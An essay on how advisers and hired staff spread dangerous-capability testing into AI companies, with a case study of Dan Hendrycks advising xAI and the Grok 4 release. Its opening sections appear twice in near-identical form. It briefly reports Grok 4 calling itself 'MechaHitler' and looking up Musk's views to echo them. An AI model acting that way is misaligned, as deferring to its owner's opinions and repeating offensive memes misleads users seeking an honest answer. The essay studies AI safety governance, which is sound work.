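# How individual advisers and staff who change employers bring safety testing into AI companies

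## What can one person bring into a company that tests AI models?

Companies that build the largest AI models test many of them before release to see whether they could help someone cause mass harm. Many of the methods came from the safety community, meaning the researchers, nonprofits and funders who have worked on catastrophic risks from AI. Some AI companies developed mostly outside that community and ran such tests after one or more of its members advised or joined them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, advised Elon Musk's company xAI from its launch in 2023. Several people came to Meta through Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. It is hard to tell whether these people introduced the testing or the companies would have tested anyway. The answer depends first on what one person can bring into a company.

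### The tests and the documents about them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A simple one works like an exam. Biologists write questions about the practical steps a beginner would struggle with when trying to produce a dangerous pathogen, such as fixing a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. The company puts the questions to its model and to human experts and compares the scores. If the model does as well as the experts, it may be able to coach a beginner. An uplift trial measures that risk more directly but costs more. Testers let some novices use the model, leave others with ordinary sources, and see how much better the first group does. Anthropic used both approaches on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by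 a nonprofit that tests AI models. The exam was LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does about the results. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the company must have stronger safeguards. Anthropic set one at the point where a model could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a framework. Nine had defined capability thresholds, and seven had written that they would try to draw out a model's full ability when testing it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework.

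A system card, or model card, is a report on a model's tests and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. The framework contains the company's promises and the system card contains the results for one model, so a company can have a good framework but system cards with little detail, or the reverse.

### Which companies have weak ties

A weakly tied developer is an AI company whose founders, funders and staff mostly come from outside the safety community. An outsider can check this without guessing at anyone's beliefs, by looking at whether the founders worked for safety organisations or gave them money, who invested, where the staff worked before, and whether the staff have written papers with safety researchers.

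Anthropic clearly has strong ties to AI safety. Several of its founders had worked on safety at OpenAI, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded AI safety research, led its first large investment round in 2021. xAI is harder to classify. Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 for AI safety research, which clearly counts as a tie, but he drew most of xAI's founding team from the general research staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other large laboratories. There is no agreed limit on how many ties a company can have and still count as weakly tied. Each company also has to be classified by the ties it had before the adviser joined, because if he counts as a tie, no company he joins would still be weakly tied.

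### Four kinds of link

A person-level link is an adviser, employee or executive who connects a developer to the safety community. A team that arrives through an acquisition includes several such links, but it differs enough in practice to treat separately. The table shows the usual arrangement, though individual contracts may differ.

| Link | Access | Authority | Pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
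| Outside adviser | What the company chooses to show, often plans and drafts more than unreleased models | Can recommend | Nothing, a token sum, fees or shares |
| Employee | Internal models, code and results within the team's remit | Can run tests; a manager decides what follows | Salary, usually with shares |
| Executive | Most plans and results | Can assign staff and money, sometimes delay a release | Salary and a larger stake |
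| Acquired team | What the members' new posts allow, plus the tools they bring | Depends on where their leader lands | Salaries, often with a share of the deal |

A job title can understate a person's influence. When Samsung entered the memory-chip business in the early 1980s, its chairman brought in Im-Sung Lee, who had worked for GE, IBM and Sharp, as a technical adviser. *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) reports that Lee helped the company recruit four more experienced engineers from the United States, who helped set its early strategy for acquiring technology. Lee's title was modest, but the chairman had brought him in, and part of his influence came through the people he helped to hire.

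### What a person can carry

Anyone can download a published test such as LAB-Bench, so a newcomer adds only the judgement of which published tests are worth running. Some test makers hold questions back so that models cannot learn the answers in training, and a company without a contact may not know that a given unpublished set exists. The questions may also belong to the newcomer's last employer, but property rights only partly prevent people who change jobs from spreading information, as the economist Kenneth Arrow observed in 1962 (cited in Singh and Agrawal, 2010, *Recruiting for Ideas*).

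A person can also bring threat models, which are worked-out routes from an AI model to a catastrophe. In one from Meta's framework, a small group of low or moderate skill becomes able to carry out complex laboratory procedures reliably. A person can bring thresholds and drafts of whole policies as well, though much of the finished material is also public. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk concerns help to novices with a basic technical background and is close to Anthropic's, and a third company could write something similar from the two documents alone. Someone who sat through the drafting would also know which wordings the drafters tried and rejected, and why.

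One person can also bring contacts. A newcomer may know which outside testers are competent and available, and may persuade former colleagues to apply for jobs. *Social Capital for Hire*, a study of committees that set wireless standards, offers some evidence that a firm can acquire contacts by hiring. It found that firms gained influence in the committees when they hired well-connected people, but gained less where several individuals already maintained the relationship between two firms. If AI testing works similarly, one well-connected adviser should matter most to a company that has no other contacts among outside testers.

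The last item is practical know-how that papers omit. Much of it concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. A model that refuses a question about pathogens may still know the answer. OpenAI's policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes at length, therefore calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the most capable system settings and the best available scaffolds (software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). OpenAI treats even the resulting score as a lower bound on what the model can do. The policy is public and clear, but it does not explain to a newcomer how to recognize that a clumsy prompt caused a low score, or when to stop trying for a higher one.

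The sociologist Harry Collins studied a similar gap in physics. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new laser design. He found that none had succeeded from written sources alone, and that every group that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who knew how. Running an AI exam is surely easier than building that laser, since the questions and scoring code can be shared exactly. Elicitation and uplift trials seem more like the laser, in that they are hard to learn from written sources alone.

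### What research on hiring has found

Economists and management scholars call the same process "learning by hiring" and have studied it mostly through patents. A patent lists the earlier patents it builds on, so a researcher can follow an inventor from one firm to the next and see whose work the new firm's patents cite.

Song and colleagues did this for semiconductor engineers who had left American firms for Korean or Taiwanese ones. They began with 78 probable matches of names and kept 28 engineers, who had filed 72 patents before the move and filed 82 after it. The later patents contained 572 citations. For each cited patent the researchers picked a control, an uncited patent in the same technology class with the nearest application date, and asked how often each kind belonged to the engineer's old employer. With P_cit as the share for cited patents, P_con as the share for controls and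 n as the number of citations, the test statistic was

t = (P_cit − P_con) / √([P_cit(1 − P_cit) + P_con(1 − P_con)] / n)

The engineers cited their old firms significantly more often than the controls would predict. They also cited firms in their old region more often, but that difference was not significant. The formula treats the citations as independent draws, which favours finding significance when 28 people made all of them. The citing patents were the engineers' own, so the result shows that they went on using what they knew, but not whether their new colleagues learned it.

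In a companion paper, *Learning-by-Hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) studied engineers who moved from American to foreign firms, using regressions suited to citation counts. They found that knowledge was more likely to pass to the hiring firm when the firm was less bound to its own past lines of work, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core technology. A biological risk specialist joining a young AI company plausibly meets all three conditions, because the company has few settled testing habits and no biologists, and the work is outside its main effort to improve the model.

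The dissertation *Knowledge Transfer by Employees Across Firm Boundaries* covers 1,833 arrivals of inventors at 174 firms in the American laser industry, with a stricter sample of 185 moves to 37 firms. In both samples, more knowledge passed when the inventor's background fitted the technology the firm was then developing. I think this is compatible with the previous result, despite the apparent conflict, because a firm can lack knowledge of a field and still have decided to enter it.

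## What can one person bring into a company that tests AI models?

Companies that build the largest AI models test many of them before release to see whether they could help someone cause mass harm. Many of the methods came from the safety community, the researchers, nonprofits and funders who have worked on catastrophic risks from AI. Some AI companies developed mostly outside that community and ran such tests after one or more of its members had advised or joined them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, advised Elon Musk's company xAI from its launch in 2023. Several people came to Meta through Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. It is hard to tell whether these people brought the testing with them or the companies would have tested anyway. The answer depends first on what one person can bring into a company.

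### The tests and the documents about them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A simple one works like an exam. Biologists write questions about the practical steps in making a dangerous pathogen that would stop a beginner, such as how to rescue a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. The company puts the questions to its model and to human experts and compares the scores. If the model does as well as the experts, it may be able to coach a beginner through those steps. An uplift trial measures this risk more directly but costs more. Testers let some novices use the model, leave others with ordinary sources, and measure how much better the first group does. Anthropic used both approaches on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey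 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The exam Anthropic used was LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and how it responds to the results. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company commits to stronger safeguards. Anthropic set one at the point where a model could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with a framework. Nine had defined capability thresholds, and seven had written that they would try to draw out a model's full ability when testing it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework.

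A system card, or model card, is a report on a model's tests and safeguards that the developer publishes alongside the model. It gives the results for that one model, while the framework contains the company's promises, so a company can have a good framework and publish cards with little detail, or the reverse.

### Which companies have weak ties

A weakly tied developer is an AI company whose founders, funders and staff mostly come from outside the safety community. An outsider can check this without guessing at anyone's beliefs by looking at whether the founders worked for safety organisations or gave them money, who invested, where the staff worked before, and whether the staff have written papers with safety researchers.

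Anthropic clearly has strong ties to the AI safety field. Several of its founders had worked on safety at OpenAI, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded AI safety research, led its first large investment round in 2021. xAI is harder to classify. Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 for AI safety research, which is a tie by any reasonable count, but he hired most of xAI's founding team from the general research and engineering staff of Google DeepMind and other large laboratories. There is no agreed cut-off for how many ties a company can have and still count as weakly tied. Companies also have to be classified by the ties they had before the adviser joined, because if he counts as a tie, no company is weakly tied once he joins it.

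### Four kinds of link

A person-level link is an adviser, employee or executive who connects a developer to the safety community. A team that arrives through an acquisition is a group of such links, but it differs enough in practice to treat separately. The table shows the usual arrangement, though individual contracts may differ.

| Link | Access | Authority | Pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside adviser | What the company chooses to show, often plans and drafts more than unreleased models | Can recommend | Nothing, a token sum, fees or shares |
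| Employee | Internal models, code and results within the team's remit | Can run tests; a manager decides what follows | Salary, usually with shares |
| Executive | Most plans and results | Can assign staff and money, sometimes delay a release | Salary and a larger stake |
| Acquired team | What the members' new posts allow, plus the tools they bring | Depends on where their leader lands | Salaries, often with a share of the deal |

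A job title can understate a person's influence. When Samsung entered the memory-chip business in the early 1980s, its chairman brought in Im-Sung Lee, who had worked for GE, IBM and Sharp, as a technical adviser. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) recount in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* that Lee helped the company recruit four more experienced engineers from the United States, who helped set its early strategy for acquiring technology. Lee's title was modest, but the chairman had brought him in, and part of his influence came through the people he helped hire.

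### What a person can carry

Anyone can download a published test such as LAB-Bench, so a newcomer adds only the judgement of which tests are worth running. Makers of unpublished tests hold their questions back so that models cannot learn the answers in training, and a company without a contact may not know that a given set exists. The questions may also belong to the newcomer's last employer, but property rights only partly prevent people who change jobs from spreading information, as the economist Kenneth Arrow observed in 1962 (cited in Singh and Agrawal, 2010, *Recruiting for Ideas*).

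A person can also bring threat models, which are worked-out routes from an AI model to a catastrophe. In one from Meta's framework, a small group with low or moderate skill becomes able to carry out complex laboratory procedures reliably. A person can bring thresholds and drafts of whole policies as well. Here, too, much of the finished material is public. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk concerns help to novices with a basic technical background and is close to Anthropic's, and a third company could write something similar from the two documents alone. Someone who was present for the drafting would also know which wordings the drafters tried and rejected, and why.

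A newcomer can also bring contacts. They may know which outside testers are competent and available, and may persuade former colleagues to apply for jobs. *Social Capital for Hire*, a study of committees that set wireless standards, offers some evidence that a firm can acquire contacts by hiring. Firms gained influence in the committees when they hired well-connected people, but gained less where several individuals already maintained the relationship between two firms. If AI testing works similarly, one well-connected adviser should matter most to a company that has no other contacts among outside testers.

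The last thing a person can bring is practical know-how that papers omit. Much of it concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. A model that refuses a question about pathogens may still know the answer. OpenAI's policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes at length, therefore calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the most capable system settings and the best available scaffolds (software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). OpenAI treats even the results of these tests as a lower bound on what the model can do. The policy is public and clear, but a newcomer could not learn from it how to notice that a clumsy prompt caused a low score, or when to stop trying for a higher one.

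In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied a gap of this kind in physics by following laboratories that were trying to copy a new laser design. He found no group that had succeeded using written sources alone; every group that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who knew how to build the laser. Running an AI exam is surely easier, since one laboratory can send another the exact questions and scoring code. Elicitation and uplift trials seem more like building the laser.

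### What research on hiring has found

Economists and management scholars have studied the same process, which they call learning by hiring, mostly through patents. A patent lists the earlier patents it builds on, so a researcher can follow an inventor to a new firm and see whose work that firm's patents build on.

Song and colleagues did this for semiconductor engineers who had left American firms for Korean or Taiwanese ones. They began with 78 probable matches of names and kept 28 engineers, who had filed 72 patents before the move and filed 82 after it. The later patents contained 572 citations. For each cited patent the researchers picked a control, an uncited patent in the same technology class with the nearest application date, and asked how often each kind belonged to the engineer's old employer. With P_cit as the share for cited patents, P_con as the share for controls and n as the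 number of citations, the test statistic was

t = (P_cit − P_con) / √([P_cit(1 − P_cit) + P_con(1 − P_con)] / n)

The engineers cited their old firms significantly more often than the controls would predict. They also cited firms in their old region more often, but that difference was not significant. The formula treats the citations as independent draws, but 28 people made all of them, so it tends to overstate significance. The citing patents were the movers' own, so the result shows that the engineers kept using what they knew, but not whether their new colleagues learned it.

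A companion paper, *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003), used count-data regressions to study engineers who moved from American to foreign firms. It found that knowledge was more likely to pass to the hiring firm under three conditions, which were that the firm depended less on its own past lines of work, the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and the engineer worked outside the firm's core technology. A specialist in biological risk who joins a young AI company plausibly meets all three, because the company has few settled habits of testing and probably no biologists, and the specialist's work is outside the core task of improving the model.

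The dissertation *Knowledge Transfer by Employees Across Firm Boundaries* covers 1,833 arrivals of inventors at 174 firms in the American laser industry, with a stricter sample of 185 moves to 37 firms. In both samples, inventors passed on more knowledge when their background fitted the technology the firm was then developing. This is compatible with the previous result, since a firm can know little about a field and still have decided to enter it. For AI testing, this suggests that a specialist will change little at a company that has no intention of building a testing programme.

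Singh and Agrawal tried to separate a recruit's own work from that of her new colleagues. They measured the change in how often a firm cited the recruit's earlier patents after hiring her, and compared it with the change for matched patents by other inventors. Use of the recruit's ideas rose by about 202%, though from a low base. The raw rate went from 0.0140 to 0.0396 citations per patent per year. The recruit herself accounted for almost half of the rise, and her contribution stayed large over the years. Inventors who had not worked with her accounted for only a third. The hiring firms had also cited these patents unusually often before the move, so earlier studies that looked only at the period afterwards had overstated the effect of hiring. Similarly, an AI company may hire a safety specialist because it already plans to test its models.

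Knowledge also flows back to the employer a person left. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should auld acquaintance be forgot*, found that when engineers left one semiconductor firm for another, the firm they left became more likely to cite the new employer's patents. A nonprofit whose researcher joins an AI company could similarly learn which tests the company finds practical.

There is less direct evidence from AI. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used about 535 million employment records and found that the top tenth of hiring firms received 73.0% of AI staff moving between firms in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010. They assume, without testing it, that know-how moves with the staff. Their data also end the year before the first safety framework appeared.

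### Professions as a route of spread

Practices can spread without any one person being responsible. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations in the same field become more alike without necessarily becoming more efficient. Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* recounts how Powell had seen colourfully dressed students run into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in muted business clothes.

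AcaWiki's *The iron cage revisited* summarises the three pressures that DiMaggio and Powell named. Coercive pressure comes from governments, as with Senate Bill 53, and from organisations a firm depends on. Mimetic pressure leads a firm to copy others that look successful or legitimate, sometimes with help from consultants or people who change employers. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members have similar training and so tend to approach problems in similar ways wherever they work. As people who test AI models come to share courses, workshops and former employers, a weakly tied developer could acquire the familiar tests through ordinary recruitment, without a prominent adviser. The 1983 paper proposes hypotheses but does not test them, so it is more useful as a list of routes to check than as evidence that any of them operated.

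### What an unpaid adviser lacks

A company can easily get information from people it does not pay. Song and colleagues cite a 1969 study of 17 research laboratories, which found that unpaid outside consultants were an important source of information. An unpaid adviser can recommend a test, explain a threat model, mark up a draft policy and introduce the company to outside testers.

The title gives the adviser no authority to hold back a release, assign an engineer to build an uplift trial or order staff to repeat a badly run test. Unless the company gives him access to the model, he cannot check whether its staff tested the final version or an earlier, weaker one. Being unpaid leaves him freer to criticise, but it also makes him likely to have another job, which limits the time he can spend advising.

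*Knowledge Transfer by Employees Across Firm Boundaries* describes a 2006 study by Ajay Agrawal of inventions that firms took over from universities. The success rate was 13% when the academic inventor had no direct part in the work and 84% when the inventor gave more than 1,000 hours of help. Some of that gap probably arose because inventors gave their time to the more promising projects. Still, an adviser who spends one eight-hour day a week with a company needs nearly two and a half years to reach 1,000 hours. The adviser also needs first-hand skill. Collins later reported that none of the laser builders succeeded when they learned from a go-between who had not built the device. A researcher who has written a benchmark can teach a company to run it, but may be of little use with an uplift trial if he has never run one.

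## What did Dan Hendrycks do as an adviser to xAI?

xAI paid Hendrycks one dollar a year as an adviser. He held no shares in the company and kept his full-time job running the Center for AI Safety. These terms are fairly well documented, but there is much less evidence about the advice itself. Advisers mostly work in private, and nearly everything public about his advice comes from his own remarks to reporters and on the social network X.

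### How he came to advise the company

Hendrycks founded the Center after a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. His research includes GELU, a formula used in many neural networks, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that AI companies used for years to compare their models. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth* also covers his later work on making models harder to misuse, such as tamper-resistant training, which makes it harder for someone with a copy of a model to remove its safeguards. He therefore had first-hand experience of exam-style tests and some safeguards, but it is unclear whether he had experience of uplift trials.

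In May 2023 the Center published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. More than 500 academics and industry leaders signed it, and according to VentureBeat, Musk played a key role in persuading AI leaders to sign. Around the same time, Musk was reportedly planning his own AI company. The Center's newsletter, which Hendrycks edits, warned that this would probably increase competition and leave developers with less time and attention for safety.

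Hendrycks then emailed Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, to ask how the company planned to approach safety. He told Time for a 2023 profile that this email led to his recruitment. He said his graduate research on safety helped him get the position, and that he did not meet Musk until late in the interviews.

Hendrycks made the first approach, but Musk had already promoted his statement, much as the firms in Singh and Agrawal's study already used a recruit's work before hiring her. xAI was concerned about catastrophic risk before Hendrycks became an adviser, but Musk had his own idea of what to do about it. He said in 2023 that the safest AI would be as curious and truth-seeking as possible, because a smarter system of that kind would be less likely to destroy humanity. A company could follow that idea without testing whether its model can help someone make a pathogen. Dangerous capability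 evaluations are much closer to Hendrycks's way of working than to Musk's stated theory, which is some reason to think Hendrycks made a difference.

xAI announced itself on 12 July 2023 and named Hendrycks on its website as the team's adviser. Peters and Roth (2023), in *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI*, covered the appointment for The Verge that month.

### Pay and other posts

Hendrycks told Time that he took the one-dollar salary and no equity to avoid conflicts of interest. The terms were apparently the same almost two years later. SCAI's *Dan HENDRYCKS* (2025), a contributor's biography on a Singapore government site, lists the same salary and no equity, and adds that he held the role "independently". This could mean that he was independent of xAI's management or that he advised xAI in his own name rather than the Center's.

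In November 2024, Hendrycks also became an adviser to Scale AI. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, quotes him as saying that the post paid twelve times as much as the one at xAI, "namely $12 a year instead of $1". He again took no equity. He said that he and Scale had already spent a year collaborating on research and on evaluating the safety and capabilities of models, so the title seems to have formalised an existing working relationship. By then he was also an unpaid adviser to Gray Swan AI, which develops tools for auditing the risks of AI models. He reportedly advised Meta later, but the dates and terms of that role are much less clear than those of the other two.

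Hendrycks also ran a nonprofit and advised at least two other companies, so I would guess that he gave xAI well under a day a week. That is probably too little time to supervise testing.

### What he is known to have done

Hendrycks says that at his first meeting with Musk he brought up competitive pressure, which he considered the largest risk factor, and that Musk "agreed we should not try to win the extinction race". Agreeing committed Musk to little. In 2024 xAI quickly built one of the world's largest AI computing clusters, in Memphis, so the conversation does not seem to have slowed the company down.

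Hendrycks also knew that xAI had run dangerous capability evaluations on Grok 4, because he said so publicly in July 2025. This is the best evidence that he had access to substantive information. He may have read the results, sat in on the planning, or simply asked an employee whether xAI had run the tests.

The idea that Hendrycks wrote xAI's safety framework, which the company first published as a draft in February 2025, is an inference from his job and expertise. He was an obvious person to ask for a draft, or for comments on someone else's. But the profiles in Time and by Goldman are older than the framework, and SCAI's biography, published two months after it, does not mention it. He may have influenced what the framework contained, but xAI already had a deadline for publishing it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other leading developers had promised to publish such policies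 in time for the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

Goldman, a reporter, suggested that Hendrycks would bring Scale connections throughout the AI industry and perhaps stronger ties to the incoming Trump administration, since he was close to Musk, who had supported Trump's campaign. Scale had not responded to her request for comment. This is a reasonable guess about why a company might want him, but it is not evidence of what he did at Scale, and his own statement mentioned only research and evaluation.

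### The release of Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. The company was already under criticism that month, because an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", for which xAI apologised. For Grok 4, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, told readers of Fortune, the company said it had carried out internal evaluations but gave no details. Its representatives did not answer her questions about whether a card existed or would ever appear.

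Other developers had set a low standard. Google and OpenAI had both drawn criticism for releasing models before the accompanying cards were ready, but they had at least published some safety information for most of their strongest models. xAI was not among the companies that agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on their most powerful new models, but in Seoul it made commitments that included disclosing what its models could do and being open about risk assessments and their outcomes.

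Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and a break from the practice of the other major laboratories. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, wrote on X that xAI had handled safety in a "completely irresponsible" way. Both men worked for competitors, as Barak acknowledged, which is a reason to check their claims, but anyone could confirm that there was no card.

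Some critics went further and said xAI had done no safety testing at all. Hendrycks denied this on X, saying the company had tested Grok 4 on "dangerous capability evals" (evaluations). Nolan noted that he did not give the results.

If he was right, and there is no particular reason to doubt him, the strongest version of the criticism was false. But outsiders learned very little from the denial. A company can truthfully say it has run such evaluations whether an engineer spent an afternoon putting a public set of multiple-choice questions to the model or the company ran months of uplift trials. Marks wanted to know which evaluations xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results seemed to call for more safeguards. The denial also left unclear which version of the model the testers had used and how hard they had tried to draw out its full ability.

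The tests would not have caught the faults that users found in Grok 4 soon after its release, because dangerous capability evaluations measure what a model is able to do, and these were failures of behaviour. When asked for its surname, the model searched the internet, found a viral meme about the earlier version and answered "MechaHitler". When asked for its opinion on a political subject, it reasoned that as an AI it had none, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that its answer would agree with them. xAI said it had adjusted the model's instructions to fix both problems, and it published the details. The episode shows little about how good the hidden tests were, but it does show that xAI released the model without checking some fairly simple questions, or without acting on the answers.

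In August 2025, about six weeks after the release, xAI published a card for Grok 4 that included results on biological, chemical and cyber tests. This fits what Hendrycks had said. For those six weeks, though, the model was in use and the public had to rely on the word of an adviser with no authority over the company.

### Whether an adviser lends a company unearned credit

Outsiders cannot watch a company test its models, so they look for signs that it takes testing seriously. Appointing a respected adviser is one of the easier ways to provide such a sign, but the adviser earned that respect elsewhere and has no power to make the company deserve it. If regulators, journalists and possible recruits then scrutinize the company less, the appointment may have reduced the pressure on it to test properly. On this view, Hendrycks did harm by becoming an adviser to xAI, even if all his advice was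 good.

Press coverage of the appointment gives some support to the first half of this argument. VentureBeat called it the clearest sign yet that xAI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were bringing ideas about existential risk to the mainstream public. xAI had launched only weeks earlier and had no product, safety framework or test results, yet the article grouped it with the other three as a company concerned with catastrophe. Musk's history of warnings contributed to that impression, but the appointment was the new development.

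However, hiring Hendrycks earned xAI credit only with people who already shared the concern. The same article quotes several researchers who thought that talk of extinction distracted from the actual problems of AI. Sara Hooker, then head of the research laboratory Cohere for AI, called the subject "a fringe topic", and Kyunghyun Cho of New York University complained of a "savior complex" in Silicon Valley. If the hire affected their opinion of xAI at all, it would have lowered it.

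His presence also didn't protect xAI from criticism in July 2025. The sharpest critics were the people who best understood what a safety adviser does, and Marks asked for details that an adviser's word cannot replace. I think this is fairly strong evidence against the idea that a famous adviser keeps experts quiet. It is weaker evidence about the wider public, because most people have never heard of a system card.

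Hendrycks said in 2023 that he joined because he expected Musk's resources to make xAI a "top-tier" AI company anyway, and he preferred to be advising it on how to make its systems as safe as possible. He still believed that xAI would add to competition, but he looked to governments or international institutions to deal with that.

The argument depends on xAI's growth being largely independent of Hendrycks, which seems right. Musk had the money and had already recruited the engineers, and nobody has suggested that a part-time safety adviser made the models better. The argument also depends on his advice having some effect, and the evidence for that is suggestive at best. While he was an adviser, xAI tested its models for dangerous capabilities, published a framework and eventually published a model card. One would expect these steps if he had influence, but also from a large developer that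 had signed the Seoul commitments and was watching its competitors.

The Grok 4 release is better evidence of the limits of Hendrycks's access. If he advised xAI to publish its test results with the model, the company ignored that advice for six weeks. If he did not, he either overlooked it or thought it not worth pressing, which seems unlikely for someone in his position. Either way, his access did not prevent xAI from withholding the results of tests it had run. Running tests takes some staff time, but publishing the results exposes a company to criticism and possibly to demands for delay. An adviser who can only recommend probably has the least influence over decisions of that sort.

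Hendrycks could have resigned in protest, which is an adviser's only real threat, but that works only once and ends the access that justified taking the post. He was still advising AI companies sixteen months later. He may have believed he was getting results in private, but his decision would also fit the critics' view that companies can disappoint an adviser without serious consequences.

### Conflicts of interest

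Hendrycks's salary of one dollar removed the most obvious conflict of interest, because he would not have become richer if xAI had released a model early or hidden a bad result. But people also value access to powerful companies, and the title was useful to him as well as to xAI. SCAI's biography of him, for instance, is headed "AI Safety Advisor, xAI" and mentions the Center only in the text below.

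The sharpest dispute over money concerned Hendrycks's investment in Gray Swan. In 2024 he played a large part in drafting SB 1047, a California bill that would have set safety standards for advanced AI. Critics pointed out that the bill would require affected companies to use auditing tools like those Gray Swan was developing, so he stood to profit from a law he had helped write. He replied on X that he would divest and continue as an unpaid adviser, which was a proper answer to the charge about money. He kept a connection with the company and some interest in its success, but most experts who advise on regulation have similar connections.

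Musk wrote on X in August 2024 that California should probably pass the bill, although much of the technology industry opposed it and it would have applied to xAI. Hendrycks may have influenced his position, but Musk said that he had supported regulating AI for more than twenty years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

In 2023 the Center received more than 90% of its money through Open Philanthropy, according to VentureBeat. Open Philanthropy's main donors are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Someone at xAI might have asked whether Hendrycks, its new adviser, was too close to a competitor. By the end of 2026 the suspicion would instead have been that he was too close to xAI.

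On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes the Center as joining a coalition of signatories, while Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the Center organised the statement. The Center accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while presenting the same work to investors as an advantage, of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

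Hendrycks had been advising AI companies until that day, and xAI competes directly with Anthropic. Babuschkin, the co-founder he had emailed in 2023, signed the statement, although he was by then running another company. The statement's introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are also racing to build superintelligence. It singles out Anthropic on the grounds that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company and uses that reputation to advance its business. Hendrycks emphasized the range of signatories, who he said disagreed on almost everything else. They include open-source advocates, critics of talk about existential risk and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Most of them had nothing to gain from helping xAI, which makes it hard to dismiss the statement as a competitor's campaign, but it remains unclear whether Hendrycks would have chosen the same target if he had not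 spent the previous three years advising AI companies.

The signatories object that Anthropic's reputation for safety brings it more trust than its conduct deserves. People can make a very similar objection to a safety adviser at xAI.

### His departure

The same Wednesday, Hendrycks appeared on a panel at The New York Times' DealBook Summit. According to Constantin (2026), *DealBook AGI panel*, the moderator, Michael Barbaro, said that Hendrycks had advised several AI companies on safety until hours earlier. If xAI was among them, as seems likely, he had advised it for about three years and four months.

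His reasons for leaving are less certain than the date. The simplest explanation is that he could not credibly lead a campaign against one developer while advising its competitors, so he gave up the posts on the day the campaign began. His remarks on the panel suggest another reason. He called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, and as an adviser to xAI or Meta he would have been asking his own clients to stop their most important work. Under his proposal, narrow systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, would be exempt, and companies could keep selling access to their existing models while making them more reliable and secure.

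Hendrycks told the audience that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for years, and "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary. He was talking about legislation and did not say that his advice had failed. But in 2023 he had said that governments would have to deal with competition while he worked on safety from inside a company. Three years later, he had given up that role and was asking governments for much more.

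## Do xAI's documents show where its tests came from?

Hendrycks's advice to xAI is private, but in 2025 the company published four versions of its safety framework and listed its tests by name in each. The first draft describes three tests from the Center for AI Safety that were unpublished or had only just come out, which is fairly good evidence that someone at the Center supplied part of the draft. The documents don't show whether Hendrycks was the person who passed the tests on, and xAI could have taken most of the rest of the list from OpenAI.

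### The four versions

xAI published a first draft on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. It covered only future models, and its thresholds were placeholders: xAI wrote "X%" and put an example in brackets. Ten days later xAI issued a second draft with the same tests and the same examples. The main change was that Grok could now answer otherwise restricted questions if the information was easy to find, for instance through an internet search.

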